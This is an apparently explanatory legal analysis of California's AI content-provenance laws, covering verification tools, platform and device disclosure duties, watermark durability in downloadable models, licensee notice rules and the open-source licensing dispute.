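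The provider's other option is to send users to somebody else's tool. That tool must itself meet the section's requirements, work with the provider's disclosures, and be clearly and conspicuously accessible from the generator's interface. This helps the student with forty visitors, who could sign pictures with C2PA records and link to a public C2PA reader. However, a general-purpose reader may display every name in a record without checking whether anyone consented. The Act forbids this, so the student would be relying on a tool that doesn't qualify.

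### Tools in service in late 2026

| Tool | Files | What it looks for | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's checker | Images, audio, PDFs | OpenAI's Content Credentials and SynthID watermarks | Whether it found each signal; for images, also the issuer, model and time if available |
| Google's SynthID Detector | Images, video, audio | SynthID from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Whether it found the watermark |
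| Google's Gemini app | Images, video, audio | Google's SynthID, and Content Credentials from many companies | Which parts of a video have the watermark; who signed the record, the edit history and any use of AI |
| Meta's detector | Images, video, audio | Meta's Content Seal watermark | Whether it found the watermark |

Google opened SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October, after limiting it to journalists, researchers and other early testers. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents it as a way to identify output from Google and its partners. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports a sample result stating that the media "was made or edited with Google AI". California's disclosure has to distinguish "created" from "altered", so this result alone doesn't give a user all the information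 the disclosure must contain.

The site also requires people to sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. The Act bars a provider from making access depend on personal information beyond what is "strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". An earlier version of SB 1000 would have let providers collect what was reasonably necessary for "user authentication", according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the final text has no such allowance. Google could argue that accounts help it stop people from probing the watermark, which is a fair reason to limit heavy use but a weak one to require an account for a first check. Google could avoid the issue by offering a qualifying tool that works without an account. The Gemini app wouldn't solve the problem, because it also requires sign-in and allows only about ten image checks a day.

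A verification tool can fail when editing damages the mark it reads. In July, Reuters made 40 pictures with Meta's Muse Image and ran them through Meta's detector before and after cropping. GDN Online reported that the tool verified all 40 originals but missed 55% of the versions cropped to between a third and a half of their original size. With only 40 pictures, the true failure rate for such crops could plausibly be from 40% to 70%. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.

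The result may not hold for all watermarks. Google's own tests found SynthID in nearly every heavily cropped or rotated photograph, and Siwei Lyu, a University at Buffalo researcher who had not evaluated Meta's tool, said the effect of such edits depends on the watermark's design, according to the University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* (2026).

### One lookup and its possible answers

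Suppose Example Labs builds a tool that, like OpenAI's, reports results for the signed record and the watermark in separate entries. Someone uses it to check four copies of flood.jpg.

| Copy | Signed record | Watermark | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original download | Trusted | Found | Example Labs vouches that its system created this file at 14:03 UTC on 5 December |
| Light crop in an app that keeps metadata | Invalid | Found | The picture probably came from Example Labs, and someone changed the file |
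| Heavy crop in the same app | Invalid | Not found | The file contains a record that doesn't match it |
| Screenshot, heavily cropped | Not present | Not found | Very little |

A user can easily misread the results in the middle two rows. OpenAI's system reports an invalid record as "not detected", with the word "invalid" in a separate field. An app that displays only the first field would hide that the file has a record. OpenAI is right not to treat an invalid record as proof of origin, because somebody could have copied it from another picture, but the user should still learn that the record exists.

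An invalid record doesn't prove fraud. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* attributes such errors to edits that didn't update the record, bugs in the software that wrote it, and versions that Gemini doesn't support. Gemini also doesn't read records stored apart from the file, and may not accept records from products outside C2PA's conformance programme. A student's accurate record could therefore fail in Gemini and pass in another verification tool.

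The Act requires a tool to output "any" system provenance data it detects, with no exception for data in a broken record. Read literally, this means the tool must show the generator's name and version even when the signature fails. Showing them with a clear warning can avoid misleading anyone and seems more useful than leaving them out.

A positive result also needs care. Under OpenAI's guide, a record counts as detected if it is either "trusted" or merely "valid" and identifies OpenAI as the issuer. If OpenAI uses "valid" as C2PA does, records signed with home-made certificates can be valid, so someone might be able to sign a real photograph in OpenAI's name. The rule may be there to help the tool recognise OpenAI's older images, but a newsroom should check that the record is "trusted" before relying on the result.

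### Why "nothing found" proves little

A tool may find nothing in a picture because a camera took it, because another company's AI made it, or because its marks are gone. Suppose people check 1,000 pictures with Example Labs' tool. Example Labs' generator made 100 of them, other generators made 200, and 700 are real. If the tool detects 80 of the 100 made by Example Labs' generator, it returns "nothing found" for the other 920 pictures, of which 220 are AI-made. A "nothing found" result therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 30% to 24%.

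Making the watermark perfect would hardly help. The tool would find all 100 of its provider's pictures, but 200 of the other 900 (22%) would still be AI-made. Most of the uncertainty comes from other companies' generators, and the Act requires each tool to recognise only its own provider's output. Now that even tiny providers are covered, nobody can try every tool. Shared tools such as Google's reduce the problem only for companies that use the same watermark.

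OpenAI tells users that a file with no signal may still have come from its systems, for example because the file predates the marks or the audio clip is too short. Google is less careful. It tells users on its help page that if Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, Google AI did not make or edit the picture, but it adds further down that repeated alterations can defeat detection. The Act doesn't prescribe wording for a negative result. An accurate message would be "We found no mark from our system, but this doesn't show that the file is authentic."

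### Personal information and consent

A verification tool may not output personal information it detects in a file unless the user concerned has expressly consented to including it. Before consenting, the user must receive a notice that identifies the personal information the tool may output. The notice must also warn that once the information is embedded and the file exported, it becomes part of the file's "permanent digital footprint" and nobody can retract it from copies already in circulation.

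Senate staff gave attribution as the reason for the exception. An illustrator who wants credit for an AI-assisted poster can agree to include her name, and the provider's tool may then display it. If she later changes her mind, the Act doesn't require the provider to stop displaying it.

The exception covers only "the user to whom the personal information pertains". If a father's prompt mentions his daughter Ana and her school, he can't consent under the exception because that information pertains to Ana, and she can't because she isn't a user of the generator.

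It is also unclear how a tool would know whether the user consented. The user gives consent when making the file, but another company's tool may read the file years later, and the disclosure doesn't have to record consent. Unless the industry agrees on a field for it, a cautious third-party tool will have to hide every name, including those of people who wanted credit.

### TechNet's objection

The Act also bars a provider from collecting, using, retaining, selling or sharing personal information from people who use its tool, or from the files they check, beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the Act. The one exception is that the provider may contact people who have opted in.

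TechNet, the trade association, objected in June that these limits kept providers from using "limited operational data needed to maintain and improve disclosure tools" and relied too heavily on user feedback. Its point about feedback is a good one, because a user who sees "nothing found" usually can't tell that the tool has missed a watermark. Users are therefore least likely to report the errors that matter most. Files on which the tool failed would also show engineers which kinds of damage occur in practice.

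The Legislature kept the limits, and the privacy case for them is strong. People with the most reason to check a file often risk the most by sharing it, such as a woman who has received a fake nude image of herself or a reporter with a leaked recording. They may not use the tool if the company can keep what they upload. A provider can also test its tool without anyone's private files, as Reuters did by making pictures, cropping them and checking the results. OpenAI says it doesn't train models on files submitted for checking and stores them only if the law requires it, which suggests that a large company can run a tool under such limits.

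TechNet's argument is stronger for security data. To detect someone testing hundreds of versions of one picture, a provider has to link those checks to an account or IP address. The Act permits limits on misuse but doesn't require them, so one could argue that the data isn't "strictly necessary to comply". A provider could reply that the disclosure must be extraordinarily difficult to remove, and that letting people probe the tool freely makes removal easier. That reply seems sound if the provider keeps only the data it needs to detect such probing and deletes it soon afterwards.

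SB 1000 loosened the rules on content that contains no personal information. SB 942 barred providers from keeping any submitted content longer than necessary, while the revised section restricts only personal information. A provider could now apparently keep an unpublished photograph of an empty building if neither the picture nor its metadata contained personal information. Morrison Foerster described SB 1000 as broadening the restrictions, which is accurate only for personal information.

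### What platforms must do from January 2027

Most people will never open a verification tool, so the platform duties will probably reach far more viewers. The threshold of two million monthly users is based on the previous year, and the Act doesn't limit the count to Californians. The Act covers a messaging service only if a user can send content to more than 100 people at once.

The governor signed AB 2713, which rewrote these duties, on 30 September as Chapter 856, after the Assembly gave final approval by 78 votes to none on 28 August, according to GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 2713* (2026). It was not an urgency statute, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day the platform duties begin. Platforms will therefore never have to follow the original wording, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025).

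| Duty | AB 853 | AB 2713 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect provenance data | If "embedded into or attached to" content | Also if "otherwise associated with" it |
| Show users what it indicates | Whether AI generated or substantially altered the content, or a device captured it | Whether the data or signature identifies the content as such |
| Let users inspect system provenance data | On the platform, through a link, or by downloading the content with its data | On the platform, through a link, or by downloading the data alone |
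| Not knowingly strip system provenance data or signatures | From content users upload or the platform distributes | Also from content users download |

Under both versions, the display must also show the name of the AI system or device, if applicable, and whether the file has provenance data or a digital signature. A platform can choose any one of the three inspection methods.

The download option changed because copyright owners had told Assemblymember Buffy Wicks privately that it would encourage piracy, according to the California Legislature. Users may now get the data without the film or photograph, in a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content. The format requirement adds little for a C2PA record, because a record moved to another picture would fail its hash check.

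The change to the display duty is more important. An April draft would have required platforms to indicate reliably "whether content was generated or substantially altered" by AI, so they might have had to judge files that carried no provenance data. The final text, which CalMatters reproduces, requires platforms to report only what the provenance data identifies. This is realistic, but a deepfake stripped of that data can appear with no notice.

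Platforms must report content that AI "substantially altered", but a provider's disclosure needs to record only that its system "altered" the content. The simplest solution is for platforms to display "altered" unchanged and let users inspect the rest of the disclosure.

AB 2713 doesn't require platforms to maintain, display or offer for download anyone's personal information. This limit applies to the duties to detect, show and allow inspection, but not to the ban on stripping. If the illustrator signs her poster in her own name, a platform may hide the name but may not knowingly remove a signature that meets the format rules.

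The ban applies "to the extent technically feasible". Platforms routinely resize pictures, after which the file no longer matches the hash in its record, even if the record stays in place. Keeping the broken record would probably satisfy the ban, but signing a new record that refers to the old one would serve users better. The larger platforms can hardly claim that they are unable to read records. Audits have found that many files go unlabelled, but IPTC notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the OpenAI images and videos in Indicator's March test.

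### How the new definition changes what platforms read

Although SB 1000's definition of provenance data narrows the platforms' task in one way, it also widens it, because it can cover records stored outside the file. Together with AB 2713's words "otherwise associated with", the definition seems to require platforms to look for records on providers' servers.

It is uncertain how hard platforms must look for provenance data. The duty to detect has no feasibility clause, and read literally, it would require a platform to run every known watermark decoder on every upload. A platform would argue that a record isn't "associated" with a picture in any useful sense if no public service connects the two. That argument is reasonable for most watermarks, since few have a lookup address on C2PA's public list, but it is less convincing where a public lookup service works automatically.

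The format condition narrows the platforms' duties. AB 853 already limited detection and inspection to data that followed widely adopted standards, but it did not expressly limit the display duty in that way. The limit now applies to all three duties. Proprietary watermarks such as SynthID and Content Seal probably fall outside it, so YouTube may have no duty under the Act to read SynthID, its parent company's watermark. If a screenshot of an AI-made picture keeps only that watermark, the provider's tool may recognise it while the platform lawfully shows nothing.

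### Cameras and phones from 2028

Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must embed a latent disclosure by default in what their new devices capture, and let users choose whether to include it. The duty applies only as far as is technically feasible and compliant with widely adopted standards. The disclosure must contain the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date. It doesn't need a unique identifier, so a person who films police violence doesn't have to publish a number that could lead back to their phone.

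## Licensed, modified and downloadable models

A platform can show only the records that a generator put in its files, and a provider controls whether the generator adds them only while it runs the generator itself. Someone who types a prompt into Example Labs' website has no access to the software that marks the picture. But if Example Labs licenses Imagemaker to another company or publishes it for download, the recipient may run that software and can change it so that it no longer adds the marks.

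### Marks that survive a download

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights usually come with ordinary code that runs the model and saves its output. Marks added by this code are easy to lose. Stable Diffusion, an image model released in 2022, came with code that applied a watermark as a separate last step, and users could turn it off by disabling one line. Watermarks that depend on specially chosen starting noise have the same weakness, because the code chooses the noise and a user can substitute ordinary random numbers.

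Signed records are even harder to build into a downloadable model, because a user who controls the signing software can misuse the company's signature. Each copy of Imagemaker could instead request a signature from Example Labs' server, but then it couldn't sign pictures offline, and a user could remove the code that makes the request.

A mark trained into the model's weights is harder to lose because there is no separate step to delete. In 2023, researchers at Meta published one such method, Stable Signature. They retrained the decoder, the part of an image generator that turns its internal code into pixels, until every picture it produced contained the same 48-bit mark. In 2024, another team removed the mark by retraining the decoder again, with little loss of picture quality. If an unmarked version of the decoder is already public, a user may be able to swap it in without any training.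 Further training on unmarked pictures could also weaken the mark by accident, because the model learns to imitate them.

A fixed mark also can't carry all the information California requires. It can identify the provider, the system and the version, but not the time or a separate identifier for each file. Code has to add those, and the user can change the code. A provider could use both a fixed mark and code, so that an unmodified copy embeds the full record and pictures from a modified copy may still be traceable to the model.

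Neither approach makes a disclosure "extraordinarily difficult to remove" for someone who has the weights. The Act should still be read to allow publishing them, because its rules for licensees and for sites that offer models for download would make little sense if publishing were illegal. A prosecutor could argue that publishing breaks the Act because keeping a model on a server is technically feasible, but the feasibility clause is better read as requiring the provider to turn the marks on by default and make them as durable as a downloadable model allows.

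### From revocation to notice

SB 942 was meant to control later changes through the licence. SB 1000 went through three approaches of its own in the versions reproduced by CalMatters.

| Version | What the provider had to do when licensing | What it had to do on learning of a breach | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 942 | Require by contract that the licensee keep the system able to embed disclosures | Revoke the licence | 96 hours |
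| SB 1000, February 2026 | Require by contract that the system include provenance data meeting the Act's criteria | Revoke the licence | 48 hours |
| SB 1000, June 2026 | Make compliance a licence term and reserve a right to terminate | Terminate the licensee's authorisation | 72 hours |
| SB 1000 as enacted | Notify the licensee of its duties under the Act | Terminate, or send a notice of non-compliance | 72 hours |

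The June version also limited the duty to breaches by an "identifiable" licensee and specified that providers need not monitor or investigate licensees. Both limits are now law. If someone removes the marks from a downloaded copy, the provider has no duty under these rules unless it learns of the change and can identify who made it.

The Act doesn't define "identifiable". For example, a provider might not know the legal name of a user called pixelfox on a model-sharing site, but could still message the account. That probably makes the user identifiable, since the main purpose of identifying a licensee is to notify it, though a provider could argue that a username doesn't identify anyone.

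### One breach, step by step

Suppose Example Labs licenses Imagemaker to Harbor Prints, which sells custom posters, on 7 December 2026. Example Labs has to notify Harbor Prints of its duties when it provides the licence. A few weeks later, Harbor Prints removes the marking software to save time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 11 January 2027, 9 a.m. | Example Labs learns what Harbor Prints has done |
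| Wednesday 13 January, 3 p.m. | Harbor Prints receives Example Labs' notice, which was due by 9 a.m. on Thursday |
| Sunday 17 January, 3 p.m. | Deadline for Harbor Prints to restore the marks or stop using the system, and to report which it did |
| After the deadline | If Harbor Prints is silent or refuses, Example Labs must report it to the Attorney General |

The notice has to tell Harbor Prints that it is out of compliance and that Example Labs must report a failure to respond properly. The limits are in hours, so they appear to run through the weekend. If both companies use all the time allowed, the process takes seven days, compared with four days for revocation under SB 942.

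The 96-hour deadline is best read as covering the licensee's action and not just its report, because the report must state which action the licensee took. Morrison Foerster also applies the deadline to both. The Act sets no deadline for Example Labs' report to the Attorney General. Example Labs doesn't have to verify what Harbor Prints reports, so a false report that the marks are back will usually end the matter.

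Example Labs could instead terminate the licence by Thursday morning. Termination would leave Harbor Prints with fewer duties under the Act than a notice would, because only a licensee that "receives a notice" has to fix the system or stop using it, and report. The June draft expressly required a terminated licensee to stop using the system, but that sentence was later removed. Unless Example Labs also sent a notice, it would have to rely on contract and copyright law to make Harbor Prints stop.

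A licensee that ignores a notice faces the ordinary $5,000 penalty, but the rule that treats each day as a separate violation doesn't mention licensees. The August amendments deleted a provision that let government lawyers seek a court order against a licensee that kept using a system after losing its licence. California's general law on unfair competition may still allow such an order.

If customers can generate posters on Harbor Prints' website, the company is probably a covered provider itself, because it has recoded a publicly accessible generator. Its daily penalties would start on the first day of unmarked posters, and the Act doesn't suspend them during the 96 hours.

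### The dispute over open-source licences

An open-source licence lets anyone use, study, change and share software. In June, GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, announced that it had joined Mozilla, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes to SB 1000. The group, called the Open Source Coalition, argued that open-source licences are designed to be perpetual and irrevocable so that developers can safely build on each other's work, and that a duty to revoke them would create uncertainty for everyone who later uses or builds on the software. The coalition also considered the duty unnecessary because the Act already applied directly to developers who modify and deploy AI systems.

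Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, replied for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software. He made three main arguments:

1. The AI systems in wide public use aren't open source, and GitHub named none whose distribution the law would prevent.
2. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, let people who redistribute software add terms of their own.
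3. Copyleft licences, which require modified versions to stay under the same licence, already provide for conflicts with the law. Under version 3 of the best-known one, the GPL, someone who can't satisfy both the licence and another legal obligation may not distribute the software at all.

The first argument depends on what counts as an AI system. The Software Freedom Conservancy's template letter for supporters, *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000* (2026), makes the narrower claim that none of the companies releases an "end-to-end" system under an open-source licence. That may be true if the system includes the training data. But Black Forest Labs released the weights of one image model, FLUX.1 schnell, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that is expressly irrevocable. The conflict over revocation concerns the licence on the weights, whether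 or not the training data is public.

The second argument is correct about permissive licences, but a provider that added the June draft's terms would no longer be offering an open-source licence. An unnamed critic made this point in reply to a post by the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026), noting that accepted definitions of open source don't allow a licence to restrict how people modify the software. The critic also argued that a provider who revoked an existing open-source licence over a modification would itself be in breach, since the licence permits modifications.

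Kühn's third argument shows that the GPL resolves the conflict by requiring distribution to stop, which is much the same outcome the coalition feared. He also correctly points out that the GPL terminates when someone violates it, but removing a watermark doesn't in itself violate the GPL.

WITNESS, a civil society group that works on audiovisual evidence, agreed with the Conservancy's analysis and asked the Legislature to keep termination as drafted. It called termination "the only tool available" to stop a licensee from running an altered system without marks. That argument would have been strong under SB 942, when a licensee with fewer than a million users had no direct duty to mark anything. It is weaker now that anyone who modifies a model and makes it available to Californians is probably a covered provider. It still applies where a company alters a model for its own staff and publishes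 only the pictures, because a company whose system isn't open to the public is not a covered provider.

### What the August amendments gave each side

The coalition got most of what it wanted. Providers no longer have to put compliance terms in their licences, and they can send a notice instead of terminating the licence. Example Labs can therefore publish Imagemaker under Apache 2.0 and leave the licence in force when someone removes the marks. The duty to fix the system or stop using it comes from the Act, and a copyright licence does not exempt anyone from other laws.

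The result still requires more than the coalition proposed. The coalition had pointed to the European Union's code of practice, under which, according to GitHub, developers need only tell downstream users about best practices in a model's documentation. In California, a volunteer who maintains an open model may have to send a formal notice within three days and report another developer to the Attorney General.

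WITNESS did not get the mandatory termination it wanted, but the amendments partly address its complaint that licensees would face no consequences. A licensee that receives a notice must fix the system or give it up, including any copies and modified versions, and the Attorney General is told about those that refuse. Like the June version, the process can't reach someone who downloads a model anonymously.

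### What the Act asks of a hobbyist

The California Legislature removed the user threshold so that the law would cover people who modify open-source models. Under the old threshold, someone could strip the marks from an open model, put the result online and owe no disclosures until it had more than a million monthly users. A rule for licensees alone wouldn't have fixed this, because the original provider often doesn't know who downloaded the model.

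If a teacher retrains an open image model on her own watercolours and posts the weights for anyone to download, she has probably produced a publicly accessible system, so she must provide the same disclosures and verification tool as any other covered provider. She must also notify licensees of their duties, which a paragraph in the licence file would probably do, and act within 72 hours if she learns that an identifiable licensee has removed the disclosures.

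Using someone else's tool is a poor fit for her case because the tool must be accessible "through the user interface" of her system, and a file of weights has no interface. The closest she can get is a prominent link on the download page, which a court would probably accept.

She might instead publish a small add-on file that changes the original model's style but does nothing by itself. Such a file is probably not a generative AI system. If it isn't, the person who combines it with the model and puts the combination online is more likely to be the covered provider.

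Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that legal duties should depend on what each person knows and controls. The licensee rules largely follow this principle, but the duty to embed disclosures is the same for the teacher and Google, apart from the feasibility clause. Slater describes how California legislators revised an age-check bill to exclude people who distribute operating systems under licences that let others copy, change and share them. SB 1000 has no similar exclusion. An exclusion for open models would have defeated the purpose of removing the threshold, but one for very small projects that leave existing marks intact would have spared the teacher most of this work.

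### Business customers

In comments quoted in a June analysis for the California Legislature, the trade association TechNet warned that companies selling AI systems to other businesses could be liable for content their customers generate, which the companies don't know about or control. The objection is weak when the provider runs the model on its own servers. The Act requires the provider to mark the picture, which software can do without anyone reviewing or approving its content.

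TechNet has a better case when the customer runs the model. The better reading of the duty to embed disclosures is that a provider isn't responsible for a licensee's changes if it supplied a compliant system and follows the licensee rules. The duty covers anything "created or altered" by the provider's system and has no exception for a provider that didn't know the marks were gone, so a literal reading could make Example Labs liable for every unmarked poster from Harbor Prints. But that reading would make the licensee rules nearly pointless, since there would be little reason to give a provider 72 hours to respond to a breach for which it was already liable.

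TechNet also objected that the June draft made developers police their customers, and asked for direct duties on licensees. The enacted text places some duties directly on licensees, but the provider still has to deliver the notice and report the result.

### Sites that host models

From 1 January 2027, AB 853 bars a model-hosting site from knowingly making available a generative AI system that doesn't place the required disclosures in its output. The law's definition of a hosting site covers any website or app that offers a system's source code or weights for download, apparently by California residents, although the definition is missing a word. It sets no minimum size for the site, so it can include Hugging Face, GitHub and a university's download page.

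When the Legislature passed AB 853, the law required disclosures only from systems with more than a million monthly users, so the hosting rule affected few models on these sites. SB 1000 didn't change that rule, but it removed the user threshold, which extended the rule to almost every downloadable model that makes images, video or audio. Models that produce only text are unaffected because the law doesn't require disclosures from them.

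It is unclear how the rule applies to a file of weights on its own. Unless its maker trained a mark into the weights, the file can't place a disclosure without accompanying code, so the rule, read literally, would bar sites from offering it. It makes more sense to judge the model together with the code its maker supplies. The rule also has no exception for older models, including those whose makers have disappeared and can't add marks.

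The word "knowingly" protects sites that can't test every upload. If a model's page advertises "watermark removed" and a user reports it, the site will find it hard to deny knowledge once its staff have read the report. Sites are safer if they never check uploads, which gives them a reason not to. Asking uploaders to declare whether their models embed disclosures would help users, but each "no" would also give the site knowledge it might prefer not to have.

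The rule that counts each day as a separate violation mentions neither licensees nor hosting sites. A site that knowingly keeps one unmarked model online for a year might therefore owe $5,000, while the model's maker could owe about $1.8 million.
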